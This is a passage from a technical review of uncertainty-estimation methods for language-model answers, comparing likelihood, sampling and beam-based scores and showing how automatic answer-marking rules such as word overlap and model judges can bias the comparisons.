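Random sampling also often produces the same answer more than once. Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, drew ten answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions from the base version of Gemma 3 4B. When the greedy answer had two to four tokens, 30% to 50% of the samples repeated an earlier one. For answers of eight tokens or more, about 17% did. How often an answer repeats indicates its probability, which is useful when only the text is available but adds nothing when the probability can be read directly.

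Fadeeva and colleagues therefore use beam search, which returns $M$ different strings, and weight each by its probability:

$$U_{\text{beam}}(y_* \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i\,(1 - g_{*i}), \qquad w_i = \frac{p(b_i \mid x)}{\sum_j p(b_j \mid x)}$$

Here $b_i$ is a beam string and $g_{*i}$ is its similarity to the given answer. In the Australian example, three beams give a score of exactly 0.30. Two beams leave out Melbourne and give 0.22, an error of 0.08. The standard error for two random samples is 0.32.

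In general, the beam has no sampling error but ignores every string outside it. Let $m$ be the total probability of the beam strings, and $g$ the gap between the average disagreement inside and outside the beam. The beam's error is then $(1-m)g$. The standard error of random sampling is $\sigma/\sqrt{M}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the disagreement. The beam is more accurate when

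$$(1-m)\,g < \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{M}}$$

To get a condition on $m$ alone, Fadeeva and colleagues set $g$ and $\sigma$ to their largest possible values, 1 and 1/2. This gives $m > 1 - 1/(2\sqrt{M})$, or $m > 0.842$ for ten candidates. They present this condition as sufficient for any distribution.

A threshold based on the largest possible $\sigma$ doesn't quite guarantee that the beam is more accurate than random sampling, because a guarantee has to use the smallest. Suppose the beam holds 0.85 of the probability, every string in it agrees with the given answer, and every string outside it disagrees. The beam then estimates the disagreement as 0 instead of 0.15, an error of 0.15, while ten random samples have a standard error of only 0.113. Let $m$ be the beam's share of the probability, $M$ the number of candidates, and $g$ the difference in average disagreement between strings inside and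 outside the beam. Since $\sigma^2$ is at least $m(1-m)g^2$, a safe threshold is $m > M/(M+1)$, or 0.909 for ten candidates.

On the same TriviaQA questions, 22.7% met the 0.842 condition. The share was 40.9% for two-token answers and 2.2% for six-token answers. Even fewer can meet the stricter threshold, so the theory covers a minority of questions, and the argument for beam search depends mainly on experiments.

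### Results on six models

In their main experiments, Fadeeva and colleagues tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 8B on six datasets. These were TriviaQA, WebQuestions, CoQA, HotpotQA (questions that combine facts from two paragraphs) and two multiple-choice sets, CommonsenseQA and ARC-Challenge. On multiple choice, the models had to write out the chosen option rather than its letter. The researchers graded answers with AlignScore and computed similarities with an entailment model. The table gives the PRR averaged over the six datasets, with ten candidates for every score that needs them. CoCoA combines likelihood with disagreement.

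| Score | Llama, base | Llama, tuned | Gemma, base | Gemma, tuned | Qwen, base | Qwen, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.410 | 0.344 | 0.471 | 0.292 | 0.376 | 0.289 |
| Perplexity | 0.452 | 0.323 | 0.525 | 0.288 | 0.372 | 0.276 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.414 | 0.376 | 0.401 | 0.293 | 0.319 | 0.299 |
| Disagreement with given answer, random samples | 0.505 | 0.379 | 0.630 | 0.206 | 0.477 | 0.327 |
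| Disagreement with given answer, beams | 0.543 | 0.417 | 0.650 | 0.252 | 0.478 | 0.355 |
| CoCoA, random samples | 0.505 | 0.404 | 0.587 | 0.314 | 0.461 | 0.334 |
| CoCoA, beams | 0.521 | 0.426 | 0.615 | 0.345 | 0.473 | 0.347 |

Semantic entropy and sequence probability are roughly level. Semantic entropy is ahead on four models, by 0.032 at most, and behind on two, by 0.057 and 0.070. Sequence probability beat semantic entropy in 32 of 33 comparisons in the earlier studies, but these results suggest that its advantage is less general.

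Disagreement with the given answer beats both on five of the six models. Its lead over sequence probability is 0.095 to 0.159 on the base models, but only 0.035 and 0.038 on the instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen, which is close to the reported errors. Length explains part of the lead on the base models. On HotpotQA, the base Gemma's PRR is 0.274 with sequence probability, 0.527 with perplexity and 0.626 with disagreement. Perplexity, which divides the log-probability by length, therefore closes most of that gap without any samples.

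On TriviaQA, which is a cleaner test, disagreement among random samples outperforms sequence probability on all six models, by 0.024 to 0.107. On the two multiple-choice sets, each score does better in six of the twelve comparisons.

The instruction-tuned Gemma is the exception in the table. Disagreement does well on TriviaQA for this model too, at 0.549 against 0.442, but its PRR is only 0.024 on CommonsenseQA and 0.070 on ARC-Challenge, hardly better than random. This is probably because the model repeats the same option in nearly every sample, so most questions get the same score. Beams, which always differ, raise the PRR on CommonsenseQA to 0.218 but lower it on TriviaQA to 0.413, so beam search helps less consistently than the averages suggest.

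The result for this model also depends on which answer the system shows. When Fadeeva and colleagues scored the top beam string instead of the greedy answer, sequence probability fell to 0.213 on the instruction-tuned Gemma, while disagreement from random samples reached 0.333. Sequence probability also fell sharply on the other two instruction-tuned models, to 0.174 and 0.090. Aichberger and colleagues found that beam search slightly improved the likelihood score, but they apparently graded the greedy answer in every case.

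### Scoring the answer the user sees

Semantic entropy can miss an error that disagreement catches, as in one WebQuestions example. When asked what currency Cyprus uses, the base Gemma gave "Cyprus pound" as its greedy answer, though the country gave up the pound in 2008. All ten random samples were some spelling of "euro". If those spellings are correctly grouped as one answer, semantic entropy is zero, which signals complete confidence. The samples' disagreement with the greedy answer, however, was 0.976 out of 1. Likelihood also catches the error, since "Cyprus pound" had a probability of only 0.091.

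Averages for the same model suggest that comparing samples with the given answer matters a lot. The degree-matrix score, which compares all the samples with each other, has a PRR of 0.469, against 0.630 for comparing them only with the given answer. Using beams raises the PRR of semantic entropy from 0.401 to 0.472, still well below 0.630. Fadeeva and colleagues attribute the gap to the fact that both weaker scores measure uncertainty about the question rather than about one answer. The zero-one scoring rule predicts this pattern.

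Better candidates also reduce the number needed. In tests on TriviaQA with three base models, the beam version stopped improving at about five candidates. On ARC-Challenge, tested only with Gemma, two were enough. Its advantage over random sampling was clearest for short answers and became negligible at about seven tokens.

### Multiplying likelihood by disagreement

CoCoA, the method that Vashurin and colleagues introduced, multiplies a likelihood score for the given answer by the samples' disagreement with it:

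$$U_{\text{CoCoA}}(y_* \mid x) = -\log p(y_* \mid x) \times \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(1 - g_{*i})$$

The score for Canberra is 0.357 × 0.30 = 0.107. If the system had shown Sydney, the score would be 1.609 × 0.80 = 1.287. A second version replaces the first factor with the log-probability per token, which is called perplexity in the paper.

They tested base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Falcon 3 7B in two setups. The system shows the greedy answer in the first setup and the most probable of several random samples in the second. The table gives the average PRR on question answering.

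| Score | Llama, greedy | Mistral, greedy | Falcon, greedy | Llama, best sample | Mistral, best sample | Falcon, best sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.409 | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.395 | 0.444 | 0.343 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.356 | 0.423 | 0.439 | 0.397 | 0.482 | 0.479 |
| Degree-matrix score | 0.406 | 0.423 | 0.483 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.543 |
| CoCoA with sequence probability | 0.451 | 0.509 | 0.511 | 0.484 | 0.526 | 0.529 |
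| CoCoA with perplexity | 0.454 | 0.494 | 0.523 | 0.571 | 0.613 | 0.647 |

With greedy answers, the product scores 0.034 to 0.042 higher than sequence probability. The gains look much larger in the best-sample setup, but these averages combine the short answers of TriviaQA, CoQA and MMLU with GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with long worked solutions. Choosing the most probable sample also lowers accuracy on GSM8K, where Falcon drops from 77.6% with greedy decoding to 20.5%.

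The study by Fadeeva and colleagues shows CoCoA's performance on short answers more clearly because it doesn't include GSM8K. With random samples, CoCoA beats sequence probability in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and dataset, and trails by at most 0.022 in the other three. Its average gain on TriviaQA is 0.074. It also performs well on the instruction-tuned Gemma, where disagreement alone fails.

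Vashurin and colleagues also tested what each part of the product contributes. With greedy answers, the product beats disagreement alone in six of the nine comparisons on TriviaQA, CoQA and MMLU. The largest gains, 0.043 to 0.093, are on MMLU. That makes sense if samples on multiple-choice questions are often identical, since the likelihood factor can then separate questions that have the same disagreement score.

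Another test used the average disagreement between all pairs of samples instead of disagreement with the given answer. Comparing samples only with the given answer did better on average across tasks, but the difference on short answers was small, with a gain of 0.002 to 0.026 on TriviaQA and CoQA and a loss of 0.001 to 0.004 on MMLU. The choice matters less here than the large gap between 0.630 and 0.469 on the base Gemma might suggest, because the likelihood factor in the product already refers to the given answer.

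If all the samples match the given answer and the similarity model returns exactly 1, multiplying disagreement by the log-probability gives zero, however likely the answer is. Adding them avoids this, and on MMLU the sum did slightly better than the product for all three models. On most other tasks the sum did worse, perhaps because the log-probability can grow without limit while disagreement can't exceed 1.

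### The probability of answers that no sample found

Samples can also serve to measure how much of the distribution is still unseen. *On the Role of Unobserved Sequences on Sample-based Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs* adds up the probabilities of the distinct sampled strings and uses the remainder as the uncertainty score:

$$U_{\text{unobserved}}(x) = 1 - \sum_{s \in A} p(s \mid x)$$

where $A$ is the set of distinct samples. The calculation requires the token that marks the end of an answer. In the paper's example, a model starts its answer with "vatican" with probability 0.8, then stops with probability 0.6 or adds "city" with probability 0.4. The two complete answers have probabilities of 0.48 and 0.32, which leaves 0.20 unseen. Without the end token, "vatican" would count as 0.8 and the total would be 1.12, which is impossible.

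On 500 TriviaQA questions answered by Falcon 40B Instruct, the unobserved probability performed about as well as a length-normalised version of predictive entropy. It kept its performance even with one sample, whereas the entropy scores depended on the number of samples. With a single sample, the unobserved probability is one minus that sample's probability, so it ranks questions exactly as the sample's sequence probability does. The result is further evidence for using sequence probability as an uncertainty score, although the paper didn't test the greedy answer's probability.

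### Letting the model choose among its samples

*Clustered Self-Assessment* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) groups the greedy answer and a few samples by meaning, then turns the groups into a multiple-choice question for the same model. For a question about Australia's capital, the options would be Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and "None of the above". The confidence score is the probability the model gives to the letter of its greedy answer.

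The experiments used seven open-weight models of 7 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The table shows AUROC averaged over the seven models.

| Score | TriviaQA, 2 extra samples | TriviaQA, 8 extra samples | Natural Questions, 2 extra samples | Natural Questions, 8 extra samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability (needs none) | 0.884 | 0.884 | 0.756 | 0.756 |
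| Semantic entropy | 0.784 | 0.835 | 0.730 | 0.775 |
| Degree-matrix score | 0.819 | 0.860 | 0.758 | 0.783 |
| Clustered self-assessment | 0.924 | 0.932 | 0.837 | 0.841 |

Sequence probability beats semantic entropy on TriviaQA for every model, even when semantic entropy uses eight extra samples. On Natural Questions, semantic entropy overtakes sequence probability with four samples for all five Qwen models, and leads by 0.032 to 0.045 with eight. It stays behind on both Gemma models.

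The sampling temperature of 0.5 may have made the scores that rely on counting perform worse. In the Australian example, that temperature raises Canberra's chance of being sampled from 0.70 to more than 0.90. All eight samples would then name Canberra about half the time, compared with 6% of the time at a temperature of 1.

Self-assessment gets most of its gain from the first two samples, which are far too few to estimate a probability. So the gain must come mainly from showing the model which alternatives exist, rather than how often each occurs. Without any samples, the method reduces to asking the model whether its answer is true, and the average AUROC on TriviaQA drops to 0.840. Leaving out the grouping step also makes the method worse, because different wordings of the same answer then compete as separate options.

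The method also produces more usable percentages. Cao and colleagues measured the average squared difference between the confidence in an answer and its mark, which is 1 for right and 0 for wrong. On Natural Questions, this was 0.17 for self-assessment and 0.32 for raw sequence probability. Giving every answer 50% confidence would score 0.25. Sequence probability can therefore rank answers well and still be a poor estimate of the chance that an answer is right.

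### What likelihood misses

The results for CoCoA and clustered self-assessment show that samples contain some information that likelihood lacks, even on short answers. Part of this information is about other wordings of the same answer. The base Gemma's greedy answer to which Beethoven symphony is known as the "Pastoral" was "6", with probability 0.169. The beam also contained "sixth" (0.314), "6th" (0.104) and "six" (0.023), so the correct meaning had a probability of at least 0.61. G-NLL was therefore 1.78 nats, while the negative log-probability of the meaning was below 0.50 nats.

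Finding other wordings of an answer helps only if the similarity model scores them as equivalent. If the ten beam strings were grouped perfectly, the disagreement with "6" would be 0.21, but the reported score was 0.561. Such errors can remove much of the benefit of finding those wordings.

Some of the new information may come from outside the samples. An entailment model adds its own information about which answers mean the same thing, and self-assessment runs the original model again on a different question. In the LM-Polygraph benchmark, consistency scores lost much of their lead over likelihood when plain word overlap replaced the entailment model.

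### Comparing the costs

The table assumes that the system shows its greedy answer.

| Method | Extra answers | Extra checks | Needs token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-NLL | none | none | yes |
| Unobserved probability | 1 or more | none | yes |
| Semantic entropy | about 10 | up to 90 entailment checks | no, in the discrete version |
| Disagreement, random samples | about 10 | 10 comparisons or more | no |
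| Disagreement, beams | about 5 | 5 comparisons or more | yes |
| CoCoA | about 10 | 10 comparisons or more | yes |
| Clustered self-assessment | 2 to 8 | grouping, then one token from the original model | yes |

Generating ten extra answers can take less than eleven times the work of generating one if the server processes the prompt once and reuses the result. With a 300-token prompt and 4-token answers, eleven separate runs process 3,344 tokens, but sharing the prompt reduces that to 344, compared with 304 for a single run. Each generated token takes longer than a prompt token because the model processes the prompt in parallel but generates each answer one token at a time. However, the samples can run in parallel. The extra work is therefore smallest for short answers, provided the system can share the prompt.

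Beam-based scores require essentially no extra generation if the system already uses beam search to produce its answers, but a system that decodes greedily has to generate the extra beams. Fadeeva and colleagues' description of these scores as adding essentially no overhead therefore holds only for generation in the first case. In both cases, a similarity model has to stay in memory and compare the strings. Cao and colleagues consider that step light and attribute most of the overhead to generating the samples.

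Extra samples can also improve the answer itself, but not by much on these tasks. In experiments by Vashurin and colleagues, showing the most probable sample instead of the greedy answer raised quality by at most about 0.01 on TriviaQA and MMLU, and by 0.02 to 0.05 on CoQA.

The extra samples can also be drawn during training, so that none are needed when the classifier is used. Cao and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict their self-assessment score from the answering model's internal activations, using TriviaQA questions with 16 extra samples each and no correctness labels. Its confidence scores on TriviaQA were about as accurate as those of a classifier trained on correctness labels, and substantially more accurate on Natural Questions, which was not used in its training.

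## How the marking of answers can favour likelihood

Most of the comparisons so far used an automatic rule to mark answers right or wrong, and these rules make mistakes that can favour likelihood in particular. Every extra token lowers an answer's sequence probability, and marking by word overlap penalises long answers even when they are right. If the score and the marking rule both penalise length, they will agree for a reason unrelated to whether the answer is correct. The similar performance of likelihood and sampling methods might therefore come partly from the marking.

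### A right answer marked wrong

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) gives a real example. When asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model answered, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." The reference answer is "1813". The answer contains all of the reference, so its recall is 1, but only one of its twelve words appears in the reference, so its precision is 1/12. The F1 overlap combines the two:

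$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \frac{1}{12} \times 1}{\frac{1}{12} + 1} = \frac{2}{13} = 0.15$$

Common cut-offs are 0.3 and 0.5, so this correct answer fails. An answer of $n$ words that contains a one-word reference has an F1 of $2/(n+1)$. The F1 exceeds 0.3 only if the answer has at most five words, and 0.5 only if it has at most two. "It is Canberra" has an F1 of exactly 0.5, so it fails the stricter cut-off.

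To see how such an error affects a comparison, suppose this was question D in the earlier set of five invented questions, where D had a G-NLL of 1.20. An answer of twelve tokens would produce that figure even with a probability as high as 0.905 for each token. The table adds invented semantic entropies. D's is low because nearly all the samples give the same date.

| Question | G-NLL | Semantic entropy | True mark | Mark by word overlap |
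|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0 | right | right |
| B (Canberra) | 0.357 | 0.802 | right | right |
| C | 0.70 | 0.950 | wrong | wrong |
| D (1813) | 1.20 | 0.325 | right | wrong |
| E | 2.10 | 1.366 | wrong | wrong |

With the true marks, G-NLL has an AUROC of 0.83 and semantic entropy has an AUROC of 1. The single error in the overlap marks swaps these scores, giving G-NLL 1 and semantic entropy 0.83.

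### Testing the marking rules against people

*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem most directly. It evaluates eight uncertainty scores using seven correctness functions, some at several cut-offs. The tests cover four instruction-tuned models of about 7 billion parameters (Falcon, Qwen 2.5 and two versions of Mistral) and four datasets (TriviaQA, NQ-Open, SQuAD and SimpleQA).

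To find out which functions to trust, they had people mark 450 of Qwen's answers four times each, using 150 answers from each dataset except SQuAD. The table shows how well each function agreed with the four sets of human marks, measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Marking rule | Cut-off | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L overlap, F1 | 0.5 | 0 |
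| ROUGE-L overlap, F1 | 0.3 | 0.20 to 0.21 |
| ROUGE-L overlap, F1 | 0.1 | 0.45 to 0.47 |
| SQuAD word overlap, F1 | 0.3 | 0.17 to 0.21 |
| BERTScore (similarity of word embeddings) | 0.8 | 0.13 to 0.16 |
| SentenceBERT (similarity of sentence embeddings) | 0.4 | 0.47 to 0.50 |
| ROUGE-L overlap, recall only | 1.0 | 0.71 to 0.75 |
| AlignScore | 0.5 | 0.82 to 0.87 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B as judge | none | 0.80 to 0.85 |
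| Another person | none | 0.83 to 0.86 |

Marks from AlignScore and the language-model judge match human marks about as well as people's marks match each other. The F1 rules do much worse, and ROUGE-L with a cut-off of 0.5 does no better than chance, presumably because almost every answer fails. No single cut-off works well on every dataset. On TriviaQA, ROUGE-L's agreement with human marks is at least 0.41 at a cut-off of 0.1 but at most 0.09 at 0.3. On SimpleQA, it is at most 0.13 at 0.1 but at least 0.38 at 0.3.

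Recall alone is much better than F1 because it does not penalise longer answers, and it needs no extra model. However, a model can raise its recall by naming several candidates. For example, if the correct answer is "Canberra", the response "Canberra or Sydney" has perfect recall.

Santilli and colleagues then looked for the shared dependence on length. The rank correlation between an answer's length and its sequence probability was −0.9, so ranking these answers by probability was close to ranking them from shortest to longest. Length correlated at −0.7 with marks from ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, and at about 0 with the judge's marks. As a result, sequence probability correlated at 0.7 with the ROUGE-1 marks but at only 0.1 with the judge's. Length-normalised semantic entropy correlated at 0.3 with both.

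They also used answer length alone as an uncertainty score. It did about as well as the real scores when answers were marked by word overlap or embedding similarity, but came last when they were marked by AlignScore or the judge. A trained classifier can pick up the same bias. The confidence of a classifier trained on ROUGE-L marks had a correlation of −0.7 with answer length, while the correlation was 0 for a classifier trained on a judge's marks.

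### How much room short answers leave

The prompt in that study asked for "a single brief but complete sentence", and some answers ran to more than 200 characters. The study therefore shows the effect of marking sentences against one-word or two-word references. The answers in the LM-Polygraph benchmark, by contrast, were short. If every answer has between one and four tokens, length can't vary much, so the bias can have much less effect.

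*The Illusion of Progress* shows the effect of answer format more clearly, because it tested the same models, instruction-tuned Llama-3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, with and without five solved examples. Both prompts asked for an answer "as briefly as possible", but the models often ignored this instruction. The table compares marking by ROUGE-L, at a cut-off of 0.3, with marking by GPT-4o-mini on NQ-Open. The last two columns give the AUROC of answer length alone.

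| Model and prompt | Marked right, ROUGE-L | Marked right, judge | Length, ROUGE-L | Length, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, no examples | 7.8% | 39.0% | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| Mistral, five examples | 20.9% | 35.8% | 0.879 | 0.664 |
| Llama, no examples | 24.2% | 43.2% | 0.834 | 0.616 |
| Llama, five examples | 28.1% | 29.2% | 0.761 | 0.686 |

For Mistral without examples, ROUGE-L marked as wrong at least four fifths of the answers that the judge accepted, and length appeared to detect errors very well. For Llama with examples, the two rules accepted nearly the same share of answers, and the difference in length's AUROC between them fell from 0.300 to 0.075. Averaged over NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD, the difference for Llama with examples was 0.021. Solved examples can therefore remove most of the bias, but an instruction to be brief may not.

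Length keeps some predictive power even under the judge, so likelihood's gain from length is not entirely an artefact. The paper suggests that models add more context when they are wrong, and that early mistakes lead to further ones. Refusals probably contribute too, because they count as wrong under the judge and usually take a whole sentence. Llama with examples refused 692 of the 3,610 NQ-Open questions.

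### Random and correlated marking errors

A marking rule can be inaccurate without favouring any score. Suppose it flips each mark with probability $p$, whatever the answer. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, work out what this does to AUROC, assuming equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Take one answer marked right and one marked wrong:

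- With probability $(1-p)^2$, both marks are correct, and the score orders the pair correctly as often as its true AUROC.
- With probability $p^2$, both marks are wrong, and the score appears to succeed exactly when it has failed.
- With probability $2p(1-p)$, only one mark is wrong. Both answers are then really right or both really wrong, and the score orders them as marked half the time.

Adding the three cases together gives

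$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{noisy}} = \text{AUROC}\,(1-2p) + p$$

If two scores have true AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.77, 10% label noise lowers the measured values to 0.740 and 0.716. The gap shrinks from 0.030 to 0.024, but the order stays the same. Random errors therefore make scores look more alike and can make a real difference look like a tie.

The noise shrinks the gap more when right and wrong answers are unequal in number. A more general formula by Santilli and colleagues implies that the noise multiplies the gap by $\alpha + \beta - 1$, where $\alpha$ is the share of answers marked right that really are right, and $\beta$ is the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong. If a model is right 80% of the time and the rule flips 10% of its marks, $\alpha$ is 0.973 and $\beta$ is 0.692. The factor is then 0.665, compared with 0.8 for equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and a gap of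 0.030 becomes 0.020.

Correlated errors are more serious because they can change the ranking of the uncertainty scores. If a rule tends to mark correct answers wrong when a score already rates them as uncertain, it raises that score's AUROC and leaves the AUROC of other scores unchanged or lowers it, as in the *Pride and Prejudice* example.

Ielanskyi and colleagues also give a formula for biased marks, but it does not cover this case. They assume that when only one mark in a pair is wrong, the score ranks the answer marked right above the one marked wrong half the time. Overlap marking errs mostly by marking verbose right answers wrong, and likelihood ranks those below short right answers far more than half the time. In the five-question example, the formula gives both G-NLL and semantic entropy an AUROC of 0.83, whereas the overlap marks give 1 for G-NLL and 0.83 for semantic entropy.

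Word choice, like length, could link a score to a marking rule. Santilli and colleagues mention rare words, which could lower an answer's probability and also make it less likely to match the reference, even when every answer has one word. For example, *The Illusion of Progress* records the answer "Elevation" and the reference "Relief" for a question about what a topographic map shows. If a model sometimes picks an unusual word for a correct answer, that choice will lower both the answer's likelihood and its word overlap with the reference. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens on short answers.

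### Choosing the rule that flatters a method

Ielanskyi and colleagues tested how much a researcher could raise an uncertainty score's ranking just by choosing how answers are marked. They compared fourteen scores on CoQA, TriviaQA and SQuAD, using open-weight models of up to 70 billion parameters. For each score, they picked the correctness function and cut-off that made it look best, then counted how often it ranked in the top three. The reference column uses an average over several language-model judges.

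| Score | In the top three, averaged judges | In the top three, most flattering rule |
|---|---|---|
| G-NLL | 0.375 | 0.688 |
| Probability of the least likely token | 0.125 | 0.500 |
| Perplexity | 0.125 | 0.444 |
| Length of the answer | 0.312 | 0.562 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.000 | 0.188 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.125 | 0.333 |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalised | 0.562 | 0.667 |

The three scores that use the token probabilities of one answer gain the most from a favourable rule, between 0.312 and 0.375. A paper that introduces one of them could therefore make it look much stronger without changing the method. Under the averaged judges, length-normalised semantic entropy reaches the top three more often than G-NLL. But a score can drop out of the top three by losing 0.002 of AUROC to two close rivals, so these frequencies can't show whether G-NLL is much worse or almost level.

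Three of the four authors (Schweighofer, Aichberger and Hochreiter) also wrote the paper that proposed G-NLL. This makes their evidence against G-NLL more convincing, but it also means their findings in its favour don't count as independent support.

They also found that common implementations of two overlap measures, ROUGE-2 and BLEU, fail on very short answers. ROUGE-2 returns zero if either the answer or the reference has fewer than two words, and BLEU does so if either has fewer than four. The answer "Canberra" therefore scores zero even when the reference is also "Canberra". Since most references in these datasets have one or two words, a study that uses these measures may be marking many perfect answers wrong.

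AlignScore is harder to assess. It agreed very well with human markers in the study by Santilli and colleagues, but Ielanskyi and colleagues found that it ranked the uncertainty methods differently from both the judges and the overlap rules. They used its smaller version with default settings, and suspect that adjusting it would bring it closer to the others. AlignScore's reliability matters here because the LM-Polygraph results for TriviaQA and CoQA depend on it.

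### Averaging over judges

A language-model judge also makes random errors. Its mark can change with the model, the wording of the prompt, or a repeat run of the same prompt. Ielanskyi and colleagues collected 14 judge marks per answer, using models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek families. When they picked one judge at random, the AUROC had a standard deviation of up to 0.04, or a 95% interval of up to about ±0.08. That is larger than most differences between methods in this literature.

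The judge affects every method in the same experiment, though, so part of this variation raises or lowers all the AUROCs together. The gap between two methods therefore probably varies less than either method's AUROC.

Their remedy is to compute the AUROC separately for each judge and average the results, rather than take a majority vote on each answer and compute one AUROC from the votes. Averaging over four judges cuts the standard deviation roughly in half, as expected for independent errors, and going beyond about ten adds little. The cost is modest because a judge has to write only two or three tokens. All the judging in the study used fewer than 40 million tokens and cost about $40.

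Averaging can't correct a bad reference answer or mistakes that all the judges share. The paper reports obvious faults in most of the 15 TriviaQA questions on which the judges disagreed most. One question asks what kodkods, margays, oncillas and caracals are types of, and its reference answer is "(Wild) at", apparently a damaged copy of "wild cat". Another asks who became prime minister of Canada "in November last year" without giving the year.

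A judge can also be biased towards a particular uncertainty score. Santilli and colleagues warn that the judge's errors may correlate with a score if the same model marks the answers and produces the score. They recommend checking any judge against human marks before using it on a new task.

### Ratings by task

Some tasks need no judge, because unit tests can check a program and other software can check whether a text meets formal constraints. Ielanskyi and colleagues therefore added code completion and constrained writing to the question-answering tasks, and summarised all the results with Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

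Each combination of model and dataset serves as a game between two uncertainty scores, and the score with the higher AUROC wins. Every score starts at 1,000 points and takes points from the scores it beats. The ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$ then imply a chance that A beats B:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 means odds of ten to one. The system can combine studies whose tasks only partly overlap. But like the top-three counts, it counts a win by 0.001 the same as a win by 0.1.

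No score was best on every task. G-NLL did well on code, as did EigenScore, which measures how much the model's internal representations differ between samples. Simple scores were often competitive, especially outside question answering. On base models, all the scores did poorly, and a random score included as a control had a high rating.

G-NLL's success on code can't come from overlap marking, because unit tests don't penalise a correct program for being long, although longer programs may still fail more often. The result shows that likelihood can do well without help from the marking, but not that it does so on trivia questions.

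### Short answers marked both ways

The best reply to the objection comes from Aichberger and colleagues, who marked short answers with both F1 and the judge. With the judge, G-NLL's lead over the best entropy score was no longer significant for any model, but the two still performed nearly equally well.

The averages suggest a simpler explanation for that loss of significance than F1 having favoured likelihood. All the AUROCs fell by roughly 0.1 under the judge, and each lost nearly the same share of its distance above 0.5. G-NLL kept 67% of that distance, while predictive entropy, semantic entropy and discrete semantic entropy each kept 68%. Random disagreement between the two markings on about 16% of the answers would have much the same effect. G-NLL's extra loss is about 0.003, far less than the standard errors. F1 may still inflate the AUROCs of all these scores, but the study shows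 little sign that it gave likelihood a special advantage on short phrases.

Few-shot results for Llama in *The Illusion of Progress* are similar, although they concern perplexity rather than plain sequence probability. Averaged over the three datasets, perplexity leads semantic entropy by 0.783 to 0.742 under ROUGE-L and by 0.784 to 0.773 under the judge, so its lead shrinks from 0.041 to 0.011.

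For Mistral with examples, perplexity does much worse than semantic entropy when the judge marks the answers, with an AUROC of 0.635 against 0.732. This could be a real exception, but the Mistral figures are hard to interpret. The paper reports that Mistral's perplexity tends to fall as its answers get longer. Since ROUGE-L marks most long answers wrong, perplexity should have had an AUROC below 0.5 under ROUGE-L, yet the reported figure on NQ-Open without examples is 0.852. None of the paper's AUROCs is below 0.5, so the authors may have reversed scores that ranked answers backwards.

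Removing the overlap-marked results from the earlier 33 comparisons with semantic entropy leaves twelve, six from the LM-Polygraph benchmark and six from the judge-marked half of the G-NLL study. Sequence probability leads semantic entropy in eleven of them and predictive entropy in all twelve. The multiple-choice results are the safest, since a letter is either right or wrong. But the later beam-search study, which also used AlignScore, had semantic entropy slightly ahead on four of six models. With better marking, sequence probability therefore still roughly matches these two entropies on short phrases, but there is much less support for the claim that it beats them.

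Some individual margins also deserve less weight. Sequence probability led semantic entropy by 0.097 in the PRO paper, which marked answers by ROUGE-L overlap with a cut-off of 0.3. Santilli and colleagues found that this rule agreed poorly with human judgements. The problem does not affect the consistency scores' lead on open questions in the LM-Polygraph benchmark, because those answers were not marked by word overlap.

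Short and long answers are also hard to compare because researchers often change the marking rule along with the length. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024), for example, used word overlap to mark short answers and GPT-4 or GPT-4o to judge long ones. If likelihood does worse on the long answers in such a study, the cause could be the length, the stricter marking or both. The judge-marked short answers in the G-NLL study are a fairer starting point because the same judge marked its full-sentence answers.

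## How the result changes as answers grow into sentences

Longer answers have another problem, which better marking can't fix. Most of the tokens in a sentence don't affect whether its central fact is right, but each one lowers the sequence probability.

### How wording hides the fact

Suppose a model answers two questions with sentences of eleven tokens each, ten for the wording and one for the key fact. In sentence A, each wording token has probability 0.8 and the fact has probability 0.95. In sentence B, each wording token has probability 0.9 and the fact has probability 0.5. The sequence probabilities are

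$$0.8^{10} \times 0.95 = 0.102 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.9^{10} \times 0.5 = 0.174$$

Likelihood therefore rates B as more certain, although the model is almost sure of the fact in A and evenly torn about the fact in B. The negative log-probabilities, in nats, show where the scores come from:

| | Wording | Fact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence A | 2.231 | 0.051 | 2.283 |
| Sentence B | 1.054 | 0.693 | 1.747 |

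The fact adds 0.64 nats more to B than to A, but the wording adds 1.18 nats less. With one wording token instead of ten, the probabilities would be 0.76 for A and 0.45 for B, and the order would be right. The order reverses at six wording tokens, where the difference from the wording first exceeds the difference from the fact.

Longer sentences make such reversals more likely. If the wording tokens vary independently, the standard deviation of their total grows with the square root of their number, so sixteen wording tokens add four times as much noise as one, while the fact contributes the same amount.

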